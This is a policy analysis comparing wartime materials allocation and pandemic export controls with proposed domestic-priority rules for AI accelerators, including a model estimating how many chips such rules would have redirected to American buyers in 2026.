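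The WPB also reduced the orders that caused the shortage. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, although by November the Army was mostly acknowledging how much its factories could produce. According to the official history, the other controls would have been futile without these cuts, which seems right. The Controlled Materials Plan probably helped keep programs realistic after 1943, but it came too late to have caused the surge.

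Nelson himself was skeptical of the plan, arguing after the war that the government had already signed its contracts by the time requests for metal arrived, so officials could not control production by rationing materials. Gropman concludes that the plan worked well but required a great deal of time and many thousands of people. The historian Paul Koistinen objects that it strengthened the control that the military and the largest companies had over the economy.

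### How the controls ended, and their return in Korea

The plan remained in force for ten quarters, until the end of the war, although metal was plentiful for much of that time. Nelson wanted to let factories with spare workers and materials return to civilian goods. The Army opposed this because workers might leave munitions plants for safer jobs. Some companies with war contracts also objected, since their competitors would be first into the postwar market. The Army forced Nelson out in the summer of 1944.

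James Byrnes, whose White House office by then outranked the War Production Board, allowed a limited return to civilian production in August 1944. He slowed it again in December, when Germany attacked in the Ardennes, and resumed it in March 1945. Ending the rationing system was politically contested, and some of the companies that already had materials wanted the rationing to continue.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and the government again started with priorities. Time reported that Manly Fleischmann, who ran the National Production Authority, would replace a "tangle of stopgap priorities" with a new Controlled Materials Plan from July 1, 1951. The plan would control the steel, copper and aluminum used in defense production. Civilian manufacturers would have to compete for whatever was left, whereas in the Second World War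 they had received their own allotments.

Officials went from ratings to allotments twice within a decade. Ratings are much quicker to start, since an agency only has to mark an order, and they work tolerably while rated orders take up a small share of output. This is probably why the Pentagon can rate all of its contracts today without repeating the priority inflation of 1941. But if a president classified the leading AI labs' orders as defense orders, rated orders could take up most of Nvidia's output. A DO rating would then be little help to the company in deciding whom to serve first, and the labs would start asking for DX ratings.

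### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Allocating accelerators would be easier in some ways than the WPB's work. The WPB needed a common unit to compare the needs of ships, tanks and tractors, and it used tons of metal. Officials allocating chips could use total processing performance (TPP), although it doesn't account for memory bandwidth. They would also have far fewer products to track. A handful of designers sell nearly all accelerators, in a few models each, whereas one wartime shipyard needed 763 kinds of steel plate every month.

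Steel could go into almost anything, so allocating it was a good way to steer a whole economy. By limiting the Army's steel, the War Production Board also limited the Army's demand for engines, workers and machine tools. AI accelerators go into data centers, so allocating them would give a government little control outside computing.

AI chips would be harder to monitor after delivery than wartime steel. Steel that a shipyard builds into a landing craft stays there, but a data center can use the same accelerator for medical research one month and advertising the next, and keep switching for years. Officials who allotted chips by purpose would have to keep checking how buyers used them, whereas the War Production Board was mainly concerned with where the metal went.

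Accelerators have more in common with the finished parts that the Controlled Materials Plan left out, such as valves, motors and turbines. In some quarters, there was enough steel for all the planned ships but not enough valves or motors to complete them. The WPB responded with General Scheduling Order M-293, issued on February 26, 1943, which sorted critical parts into three groups:

- For the least critical, manufacturers had to report their capacity, orders and shipments.
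- For the next group, they also had to submit delivery schedules and could ship only on a schedule that the WPB had approved.
- For the most critical, a buyer needed the WPB's permission before placing an order, and the WPB could choose which factory would fill it.

The WPB could also freeze an approved schedule so that no other official could move an order ahead by raising its rating. An equivalent rule for chips would have the Commerce Department approve Nvidia's deliveries customer by customer. That would be far more intrusive than the GAIN AI Act or the January 2026 export rule, which still let the seller choose which American customer waits.

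AI chips differ from wartime materials mainly in where they are made. American mills had to honor allotment numbers, and the WPB could compel any producer in the country to accept a war order. A US agency could allocate Nvidia's finished chips similarly, but it has no such power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan or over South Korean memory makers. The United States and Britain set up a Combined Raw Materials Board in January 1942 to coordinate their supplies. A similar board for chips would need the agreement of Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies would have to give up business from their most profitable customers on American instructions.

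Accelerators also go out of date quickly. A shipyard could still build a ship with steel it had kept for 18 months, but accelerators stored that long may be outdated. Hoarding chips is therefore more expensive than hoarding steel was, but hoarding places in the queue is not. Wartime experience suggests that buyers will inflate their requests whenever officials use those requests to divide supply. The GAIN AI Act's requirement for a documented order with a price would make inflating requests harder than it was in 1943, when agencies could submit a larger estimate, but a company with plenty of cash could still order early and resell what it did not need.

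Timing may be the main practical difficulty. The WPB needed eight months to get its plan fully running. By then parts were scarcer than metal for many programs, and by 1944 the main shortage was of workers. The scarcest input for accelerators has changed just as quickly, from packaging in early 2025 to memory in late 2026. Officials who set out to ration packaging in 2025 could have spent most of a year writing the rules and finished after memory had become the problem. A rule that covers only finished chips avoids the need to predict the next scarce input. But it would not build more plants or cancel orders that nobody could fill, which is what relieved the wartime shortages.

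## What happened when pandemic supplies were reserved for domestic buyers?

In 2020 and 2021, several governments reserved masks, gloves and vaccines for their own people. Those rules are a closer test of domestic priority than the wartime metal controls, because they covered finished goods that foreign customers had often already ordered. The American rule on protective gear lasted almost 15 months, but it exempted much established trade, and there is little evidence that it kept much gear in the country. India's halt to vaccine exports did far more harm abroad, because many poorer countries had no other supplier ready.

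### How the American export rule worked

On April 3, 2020, President Trump told FEMA to keep five kinds of protective equipment in the country. The agency's rule took effect four days later, according to FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020). The rule covered N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles), other disposable respirators, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves. Nobody could export these goods without FEMA's approval unless an exemption applied.

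FEMA's order reserving pandemic supplies for domestic buyers was the one recent allocation order under the Defense Production Act. Trump had already made the required findings on scarcity and hardship in a March 18 executive order, and they covered all medical resources needed to fight the virus. FEMA skipped public comment, citing the emergency. Officials could act this fast partly because they only had to stop goods at the border, whereas the War Production Board had to divide metal among thousands of users.

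Most exporters already had to declare shipments in a customs database. Customs officers checked the entries for covered goods, held any shipment that did not qualify for an exemption, and notified FEMA. A working group that included the State, Commerce and health departments then advised on each case. FEMA could return the goods for sale in the United States, buy them with a rated order, or allow the export. FEMA aimed to answer within 72 hours, according to its *(Previous Version) Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment for COVID-19* (2021).

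Officials focused enforcement of the PPE export ban on shipments of more than 10,000 units worth at least $2,500, according to ICAT Logistics' customer notice *PPE Export Ban Exceptions* (2020).

### Who was exempt

The original rule exempted only American manufacturers with foreign customers they had supplied continuously since at least January 1, 2020. To qualify, a manufacturer also had to have distributed at least 80% of its domestic production of the item in the United States over the previous 12 months.

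Suppose a company made 100 million masks in American factories that year, sold 85 million at home and sent 15 million to a Canadian hospital group under a 2018 contract. It could keep shipping to Canada. If it had sold only 75 million at home, FEMA could have held its exports for review. A broker who bought a million masks in March to resell in Europe had no exemption.

The 50% cap in the January 2026 chip rule is also based on past shipments, but it is looser than the 80% test for masks. A chip seller can send China one chip for every two it has shipped to American users, so China can receive up to a third of the combined total. However, a chip seller cannot exceed its cap, whereas a mask maker that failed the 80% test only faced a review.

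FEMA added ten more exemptions effective April 17, listed in the Federal Register's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020). They included charitable donations, transfers to a company's own foreign facilities, and anything for use in Canada or Mexico. FEMA reasoned that a lack of protective gear for Canadian and Mexican workers would hurt the supply chains they shared with American factories. For several exemptions, including the one for Canada and Mexico, exporters had to send a signed letter explaining the shipment's purpose.

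By May 2021, sellers could also apply to export a surplus. According to FEMA's *Information for Exporters with a Surplus of Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021), the seller had to show that it had tried in good faith to sell the goods in the United States and failed. It also had to report the gap between domestic demand and production, as far as it knew, and explain why the export would not leave domestic demand unmet. FEMA said it would try to decide within three business days. This process resembles the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal but lacks its backlog test.

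### What the rule changed and what rising output changed

FEMA extended the rule twice and changed the list of covered supplies each time. In August 2020, it dropped reusable respirators because it had been able to fill every recent order for them. It also dropped disposable respirators other than surgical N95s, limited gloves to nitrile ones, and added surgical gowns. In December, it added syringes and needles because it expected COVID-19 vaccinations to overlap with a record season for flu shots.

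The extensions list how many items state, local, tribal and territorial governments had requested from FEMA but not yet received. The August figures come from the Federal Register (2020) and the December figures from its *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020).

| Item | Unfilled on August 4, 2020 | Unfilled on December 9, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
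| Surgical masks | Over 28 million | Over 13 million |
| Nitrile gloves | Over 139 million | Over 168 million |
| Surgical gowns | Over 11 million | Over 1.2 million |
| N95 respirators | Over 6 million | No figure given |

The same export rule covered all of these goods between the two dates, yet unfilled requests for masks fell by about half while those for gloves rose by about a fifth. Something other than the rule must explain most of the difference. The United States imported nearly all its nitrile gloves, mostly from Malaysia, so there were few American-made gloves to keep at home. Unfilled requests are an imperfect measure, because they varied widely from day to day, as FEMA warned, and leave out hospitals that bought privately.

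Rising output probably did much more to increase the domestic supply of respirators than reserving them for domestic buyers. 3M, the largest American maker, made 35 million a month in the United States in April 2020 and about 95 million a month by the end of the year. Keeping every mask from 3M's American factories in April could not have gained the government more than 35 million a month.

The government has not published a count of the shipments FEMA kept. GAO describes one use of the order, in April 2020, when the health department made two American companies sell it face masks they had imported. The rule may also have discouraged brokers from trying to export, which seizure records would not show.

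FEMA lifted its export restrictions on surgical masks, syringes and needles on May 19, 2021. The remaining restrictions expired on June 30, and FEMA's *Information Update about the Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021) confirmed the next day that none were left.

### The dispute with 3M

Before the rule took effect, the administration had tried to stop 3M's exports. On April 2, 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act to make 3M prioritize FEMA's orders for N95 respirators. Brennan (2020) reported in *3M questions Trump order to halt respirator exports* that the administration also asked 3M to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. Unlike the priority for FEMA, this request was not binding.

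3M publicly refused the next day, citing the "significant humanitarian implications" for health workers in countries where it was a critical supplier. It also argued that other countries would retaliate, as some already had, leaving the United States with fewer respirators, according to IMPO's *3M Responds to DPA, Says Company Has 'Gone Above and Beyond'*. That same week, 3M obtained China's permission to ship 10 million respirators from its Chinese factory to the United States.

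3M and the Trump administration settled on April 6. The company agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from China, and to keep supplying Canada and Latin America. Trump said "the 3M saga ends very happily," according to Caixin Global's *Amid Medical Supply Spat With Canada, U.S. Gives 3M Green Light* (2020).

The deal would bring in 55.5 million respirators a month, well above 3M's entire American output at the time. This makes the company's argument about retaliation look strong, although the danger came from China rather than the customers Trump wanted to cut off. If Beijing had kept those respirators, the United States would have lost more than it could have gained by stopping all of 3M's exports. But the deal mostly moved supply around, since many of the imported respirators would presumably have gone to hospitals in Asia otherwise.

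There is less evidence that any country actually retaliated against the United States. Accountable.US (2020), a campaign group critical of the administration, reported that South Africa blocked a mask shipment to Idaho in retaliation for Trump's policy. Many countries were restricting mask exports that spring because they were short themselves, so it is hard to tell retaliation from ordinary hoarding.

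### How vaccine ratings displaced an eye drug

Priority ratings caused a different problem, because vaccines and other medicines shared factories. Tepezza was the only drug US regulators had approved for thyroid eye disease, which can threaten sight. Its maker, Horizon Therapeutics, had reserved time at a plant in Bloomington, Indiana, owned by Catalent, a contract manufacturer that also worked on COVID-19 vaccines.

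In December 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the U.S. government's vaccine program, ordered the manufacturer Catalent to prioritize certain vaccines. Horizon Therapeutics (2020) announced on December 17 that Catalent had then canceled guaranteed production slots for Horizon's drug Tepezza. Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed* reported that Tepezza supplies would run short from the end of that month, but could not establish which vaccine had taken the slots.

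The shortage lasted until April 2021. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* estimated that about 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months. Horizon's dates suggest a gap of a little over three months, but some patients probably missed doses before supplies ran out or waited for an appointment after they resumed.

Regulators let Horizon make more vials in each production slot, Horizon Therapeutics (2021) reported on March 30, so it did not have to wait for the vaccine orders to end. The rating had caused the shortage, and higher output per slot ended it. Horizon lost a full quarter of Tepezza revenue but later expected more than $1.55 billion in sales for the year, according to Scrip's *With Return Of Tepezza Supply, Horizon Is Ready To Get Back*. The harm to patients was more lasting, since the disease can do permanent damage.

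Companies with priority ratings also competed with each other. Health officials told GAO that more than 10 of them were trying to buy meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95s, at the same time. Each had a legal claim to go ahead of ordinary customers, but this gave them little advantage over each other. In the spring of 2020, agencies started meeting to assess how a new rating would affect suppliers before issuing it.

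### Vaccine export limits in Europe and India

The European Union began requiring authorization for vaccine exports on January 30, 2021, after AstraZeneca warned that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned. National governments decided on each application, with the European Commission's advice. Exports to COVAX, the international program that supplied poorer countries, were exempt.

On March 4, Italy blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Later that month the Commission reported that the EU had approved 380 applications, for around 43 million doses, and refused one. The blocked doses were therefore about 0.6% of the total.

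The number of refused exports may understate the effect of the EU's controls. In April, Australia's government said that 3.1 million of the 3.8 million doses it was due from Europe had not arrived, while the Commission said it had stopped only one shipment. Both could be right if AstraZeneca, which was already far behind on its European contract, never applied to export the rest. But AstraZeneca was making too few doses to supply all its buyers under any rule. The EU's system ran until the end of 2021, and by then EU factories had exported more than a billion doses.

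India's restrictions were less formal but far more severe. In late March 2021, as infections rose, exports from the Serum Institute of India, the main supplier to COVAX, nearly stopped. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, said the program had received 28 million doses from the company and that up to 90 million more, due in March and April, would be late. By May, UNICEF expected COVAX to be about 190 million doses short at the end of June, though delays at other manufacturers caused part of the shortfall.

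Bangladesh had bought 30 million doses directly from the Serum Institute but received only 7 million. It stopped giving first doses in late April and turned to Chinese vaccines.

Unlike the American mask rule, the Indian export halt clearly diverted a large quantity of goods. The Serum Institute was making roughly 60 to 70 million doses a month that spring, so delivering 90 million over two months would have taken about two-thirds of its output. Exports to COVAX resumed in late November, when the company was making more than 200 million doses a month and most Indian adults had received a first dose.

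American priority ratings also affected vaccine production in India. US suppliers of filters and other vaccine materials had to fill rated orders first, and in April 2021 the Serum Institute of India's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, publicly asked President Biden to allow exports of these materials. The US government then sent India filters from its own pending orders. Priority ratings can delay foreign factories that depend on the same supplies, even when the ratings don't explicitly restrict exports.

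### Which findings carry over to accelerators

The Tepezza case applies best to AI chips. Accelerators share packaging and memory lines much as Tepezza shared Catalent's plant, so a large rated order for military chips could force suppliers to cancel production that other customers had reserved. Officials might not know whom they had displaced until those customers complained. Several companies with ratings could also compete for the same high-bandwidth memory, as mask and ventilator makers did for meltblown fabric.

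The 3M dispute is also relevant to chips, since American chip designers depend on Taiwan and South Korea even more than 3M depended on its Chinese factory. FEMA decided in less than two weeks that it had to exempt Canada and Mexico. A chip rule that put Americans ahead of everyone would create a similar problem by cutting off the countries that make the chips. The GAIN AI Act's later drafts avoided this by giving Americans priority only over buyers in countries of concern, such as China.

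FEMA's method of inspecting exports at the border would work poorly for chips. Masks made in the United States had to pass through American customs before export, but most accelerators are made in Asia and can ship directly to foreign buyers. Export licenses can cover those shipments, so they suit chips better.

The biggest difference between pandemic supplies and AI chips may be how quickly output can grow. 3M nearly tripled its American production in eight months, and the Serum Institute more than tripled its own within the year, so domestic priority was needed only temporarily. Nvidia expects its bottleneck to last until at least January 2028, and demand for accelerators won't fall when an emergency ends. A priority rule for chips could therefore stay in force for years and would have more time to change who holds them.

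Foreign buyers of accelerators have an option that Bangladesh lacked. They can rent computing power from a data center in another country, so losing a shipment of chips does not necessarily cut off their access to computing.

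## Would domestic priority change who holds frontier compute?

A rule that put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones would have changed very little about who held frontier compute in 2026. American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and export controls already keep the newest ones out of China. A rule that put Americans ahead of every foreign buyer could have moved about 11% to 22% of the year's output to American buyers, mostly from buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Asia outside China. Neither rule would have moved any chips if there had been enough for everyone.

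### Location, ownership and use

A chip, its owner and its user can be in different countries. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, reported that ByteDance rents Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a Malaysian cloud provider. US law would not let Nvidia sell those chips to ByteDance, but ByteDance can use them without owning them or bringing them into China.

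Most public estimates of who has AI computing power come from Epoch AI, which publishes separate figures for location, ownership and use. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, on 8-bit arithmetic. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

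Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had about 25%, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, mostly in its own TPUs, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

Some of the largest users of AI chips own almost none. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

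| Developer | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceX |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world's 20 million. The rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, search features and the work of other cloud customers. A chip that moves from a foreign buyer to an American one will therefore probably not end up in a frontier lab.

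Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly all the compute American cloud companies have left after serving American labs, so it is a ceiling rather than a likely value. Even the lower figure is more than half of what Chinese companies openly own.

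Chinese developers can also reach customers through American data centers without renting anything. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argued that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for an American customer, the chip's location, owner and user are all American.

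The existing rules and proposals affect different parts of this picture:

- The GAIN AI Act would have favored American buyers, so it was mainly about ownership.
- The January 2026 rule protects only orders for chips that customers will use in the United States, so it is about location.
- The Remote Access Security Act, another bill in Congress, deals with use. It would redefine exports to include remote access, so cloud companies would have to check that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

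A Chinese company that lost a shipment under either of the first two could still rent the same kind of chip in Malaysia, unless Congress also restricted rentals. The chip package for the 2027 defense bill includes some rental limits.

### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by converting chipmakers' revenue into numbers of chips, then dividing the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Its *AI Chip Owners* describes several weaknesses in this method. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to a server assembler, which can be months before a chip is running in a data center. Some data centers have several owners. A significant minority of chips belongs to buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other."

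The location estimates rely on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of these chips appear in trade data when they leave the island. The best evidence of chip use is data center power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that figure into a number of chips.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound because outsiders can verify so few clusters there. Epoch AI also excludes smuggled chips from its ownership figure and separately estimates them at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share from about 5% to about 8%, which accounts for much of the gap between the ownership and location figures.

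Nvidia's accounts can make the American share look much smaller than it is. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* cites figures that attribute 47% of the company's 2024 revenue to the United States and 13% to China, which ranked behind Singapore and Taiwan. Such figures generally follow the customer's billing address, and many of Nvidia's direct customers are Asian companies that build servers and ship them to American data centers. Trade data is therefore a better guide to where the chips end up.

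### Do exports leave American buyers short?

The case for domestic priority assumes that each chip sold abroad is one fewer for American buyers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, stated that if supply is inelastic, sales to China mean fewer chips for customers in the United States and the rest of the world.

It gave two ways this could happen. The usual argument is that global demand could exceed manufacturing capacity. The other is that Chinese cloud companies with better chips could take business from American ones, which would then buy fewer chips. The second could happen even when chips are plentiful, and a right of first refusal would not prevent it because the American companies would no longer want the chips.

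There is good evidence that capacity is short. According to Epoch AI, advanced logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been in tight supply since 2023. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, describes demand as still outstripping supply. Lewis (2026), in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, reported that TSMC was meeting only a third of the demand for its most advanced production. The true gap is probably smaller because buyers over-order.

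Opponents of domestic priority have three main replies.

**Older chips may not be scarce.** In late summer 2025, rumors spread that Nvidia's H100 and H200 had sold out. Huang seemed to confirm them on an earnings call, saying "The buzz is, everything is sold out" and that AI startups were scrambling for capacity. According to Transformer, Nvidia then clarified that cloud companies had rented out their chips but that Nvidia still had chips to sell.

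Later evidence fits this correction. Lewis reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in January 2026, a few months after the rumors. Most of the H200s that reached Hong Kong later that year therefore probably came from this stock. If so, exporting them used no new factory capacity.

But the stock doesn't prove that Americans had turned the chips down. Nvidia may have been keeping them for Chinese customers after Trump's December announcement.

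**Older chips may use different production lines.** This argument was weak in 2025, when TSMC made the H200's generation and Blackwell on closely related processes. It is stronger now because the newest chips from several designers use 3-nanometer lines, and Nvidia now buys much of TSMC's 3-nanometer output. Making a new H200 may therefore no longer take logic capacity from Nvidia's best chips.

The H200 still needs memory and packaging. It has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while the B300, one of the best Blackwell chips, has 288. Two H200s use about as much memory as one B300 but together have only half to four-fifths of its computing power, depending on the type of arithmetic. When memory is the scarcest input, making H200s for China yields less computing power than using the same memory for B300s.

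When displacement happens also matters. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them with memory about 8 weeks before it ships. Until packaging starts, a designer with unused H200 dies can still put the memory meant for them on a newer chip. After that, only the finished H200 is available, and an American buyer has to want that chip.

**Power may be scarcer than chips.** Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cites two of the largest chip buyers to make this case. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been "short the space or the power" in recent years, not really short of processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said the next day that the bottleneck might be power, but "at some point, it may move to chips."

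Jassy's guess about chips now looks right. By August 2026, Nvidia could not meet its customers' forecasts, and memory prices were rising sharply. But power still matters. If a rule redirects chips from a Gulf data center that has electricity to an American company that does not, the chips will sit in storage and the world will have less working compute for a while.

Exports of newly made chips therefore probably delayed some American orders in 2026. It is less clear whether exports of finished H200s did, and nobody can tell without knowing how many Americans would have bought them.

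### A model of who gets the chips

A small model can help estimate how many chips a priority rule would redirect. Let S be the number of chips that sellers can supply in a year, and let D and F be the numbers that American and foreign buyers want at the current price, even if that price leaves some buyers without chips.

Suppose that without a rule, sellers cut every order by the same proportion in a shortage. Americans then get D × S / (D + F) chips. With a right of first refusal over all foreign buyers, Americans get everything they want up to S, and foreigners get what is left. There are three cases:

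- **American demand alone exceeds supply (D > S).** Foreign buyers get nothing. The rule moves all the chips they would otherwise have received, F × S / (D + F).
- **Only combined demand exceeds supply (D < S < D + F).** Americans get everything they want. The rule moves only the chips they were missing, D × (D + F − S) / (D + F).
- **Supply is ample (S ≥ D + F).** The rule moves nothing.

| Case | S | D | F | Americans get without the rule | Americans get with it | Chips moved |
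|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American demand alone exceeds supply | 100 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Only combined demand exceeds supply | 100 | 90 | 30 | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| Supply is ample | 100 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The number of chips the rule moves is always the smaller of the number foreign buyers would have received without it and the number American buyers wanted but would not have received. This holds however sellers would otherwise divide their chips. If a seller already favors its American customers, for example, they have less unmet demand, so the rule moves fewer chips.

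The GAIN AI Act's backlog test would go further than this model. In the middle row, foreigners would still get ten chips under first refusal, but under the backlog test a late American order would keep those chips from going to a country of concern. Americans don't want those chips at the going price, so the seller would have to find buyers in other countries or keep them.

### What the rules would have moved in 2026

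For supply, the model uses an Institute for Progress estimate, cited by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that American companies will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s in 2026. If that total is 100 units, one unit is about 69,000 B300s.

In the first half of 2026, about 78 of every 100 units went to the United States and 22 to the rest of the world. Hardly any American chips reached China legally before July, so the model estimates China's share from export approvals instead. The nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May are worth 3 to 5 units, depending on how an H200 is compared with a B300. The model uses 4, which is generous because many of those chips never reached the mainland. That leaves 18 for everyone else, including Europe, the Gulf and Japan. The 22 foreign units also include one or two units of Chinese-made chips, which the model doesn't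 account for.

The size of the shortage is the least certain input. Nvidia's November forecast implied that it could deliver about 175 chips next year for every 200 that customers wanted. If buyers of all AI chips faced the same gap in 2026, then for every 100 units available, Americans would have wanted about 89 and foreigners about 25.

| Scenario | United States | China | Everyone else | Moved to Americans | In B300s |
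|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| First refusal over China only | 82 | 0 | 18 | 4 | About 275,000 |
| First refusal over all exports | 89 | 2 | 9 | 11 | About 770,000 |
| First refusal over all exports, severe shortage | 100 | 0 | 0 | 22 | About 1.5 million |

The last row applies if buyers were getting less than 78% of what they wanted, because American demand alone would then exceed supply. TSMC's reported figure of one-third is far below that threshold, but Nvidia's own forecast is not.

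Over-ordering would lower all of these estimates. If Americans really needed only 82 units, neither rule could move more than 4.

#### A rule covering China only

The gain of 4 units is close to the most that a China-only rule could have achieved, because it assumes that Americans would have taken every H200. If they had wanted only newer chips, the rule would have moved nothing from Nvidia's existing stock. The seller could also have spread the extra chips among all its customers outside China, as Section 1's example of the Japanese customer suggested, and Americans would then have gained about 3 units.

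New production could have raised the figure, since the memory in 880,000 H200s would be enough for about 430,000 B300s, or 6 units. But this assumes Nvidia could have found logic dies and packaging for all the B300s.

An extra 4 units would increase the American supply by 5%, but losing them would matter much more to China. Lewis cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. The think tank also estimated that the 50% cap would let American companies sell China about 900,000. These imports would roughly triple what Chinese companies could otherwise add, so if Beijing had let the chips in, a strict right of first refusal could have removed about two-thirds of China's new supply.

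A China-only priority rule would work mainly as an export control, slowing Chinese companies far more than it would help the Americans it is meant to serve. Slowing Chinese companies is a reasonable goal, but a lower cap would achieve it more directly and would not depend on whether Americans wanted the chips.

The think tank's estimate of 900,000 is also close to the number BIS had approved by May, which suggests that the cap may have limited approvals.

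#### A rule covering all exports

No version of the GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of those in Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom. A rule that did would mainly hurt allies and the Gulf states. In the milder shortage, foreign countries other than China would lose about 9 of their 18 units, while China would lose only 2.

Some of those foreign units already belong to American companies. US-headquartered cloud companies have accounted for about 80% of the world's advanced AI computing power since 2022, but 72% of the world's total is in the United States. If both estimates are right, American companies own at least 8% of the total in data centers abroad, more than a quarter of all the computing power outside the country.

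The effect would therefore depend heavily on how the rule defined an American buyer:

- If it went by the buyer's nationality, Microsoft's order for a data center in Germany would count as domestic. At least 6 of the 22 foreign units would probably be out of the rule's reach, leaving about 16 that it could move.
- If it went by location, the same order would count as foreign. The rule might then move Microsoft's chips from Frankfurt to Virginia without changing who owned them.

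Cloud services would soften the effect on who can use compute. A German carmaker that could no longer buy accelerators might rent them from an American company's data center in Virginia. It would not control the hardware, and its access would depend on American law, but it could still do much of its work. Governments that want chips on their own soil for military or privacy reasons would lose more.

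### How price would change the answer

A right of first refusal matters only because Nvidia charges less for its scarcest chips than buyers would pay. If it raised prices until demand matched supply, every American buyer willing to pay the new price would already have chips, and the right would not change who gets them. Nvidia's planned price increases should therefore weaken any priority rule, though its own forecast of unmet demand suggests that they will not end the shortage.

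The right also doesn't entitle Americans to a lower price than foreign buyers would pay. Suppose an American university would pay $20,000 for an H200 and a Chinese company would pay $30,000. If Nvidia offers the chips to Americans at $30,000, the university declines and the chips go to China. The GAIN AI Act would not have prevented this, because it would only have barred sellers from giving foreigners better terms than Americans. Buyers in a country that cannot get better chips may well be willing to pay more for an H200 than Americans.

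The American Action Forum, which opposes the GAIN AI Act, argues that startups and universities lack chips mainly because they cannot afford them. In the model, such buyers are not part of D, so a right of first refusal would not help them. This seems right for the newest chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need expensive buildings. The objection is weaker for older chips, since a university may be able to afford a few hundred H200s but not find a seller willing to supply so few.

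Brookings argues that a right of first refusal could also push prices down. A foreign buyer who knows an American buyer can take over a deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate one, and public notices would reveal the terms to the seller's competitors. In a shortage, this should cost Nvidia little, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. It would cost Nvidia more if chips were plentiful, because the company would need foreign buyers and American buyers would have no reason to use their right.

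### How more output would change it

In the model's milder shortage, buyers want about 114 units and sellers can supply 100. If demand stayed the same, a 14% rise in output would end the shortage and any effect of first refusal. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 14% rise would take about seven weeks.

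Demand is rising, however. Hyperscalers' capital spending is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Nvidia's bottleneck is expected to last through January 2028, which suggests that demand will exceed supply for at least another year. The model would then apply again in 2027, with larger numbers.

Rapid growth also puts the size of the transfers in perspective. At the current rate, quarterly output doubles about every nine months:

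- The 5% gain for Americans under a China-only rule equals about three weeks of growth.
- Their 14% gain under an all-exports rule equals about seven weeks.
- Foreign buyers, who would lose half their chips under an all-exports rule in the milder shortage, would be about nine months behind.

The delay for foreign buyers would not shrink while the rule and the shortage lasted. A nine-month delay could be serious for a national AI program, since a company building models with last year's amount of computing power may struggle to compete with one that has this year's.

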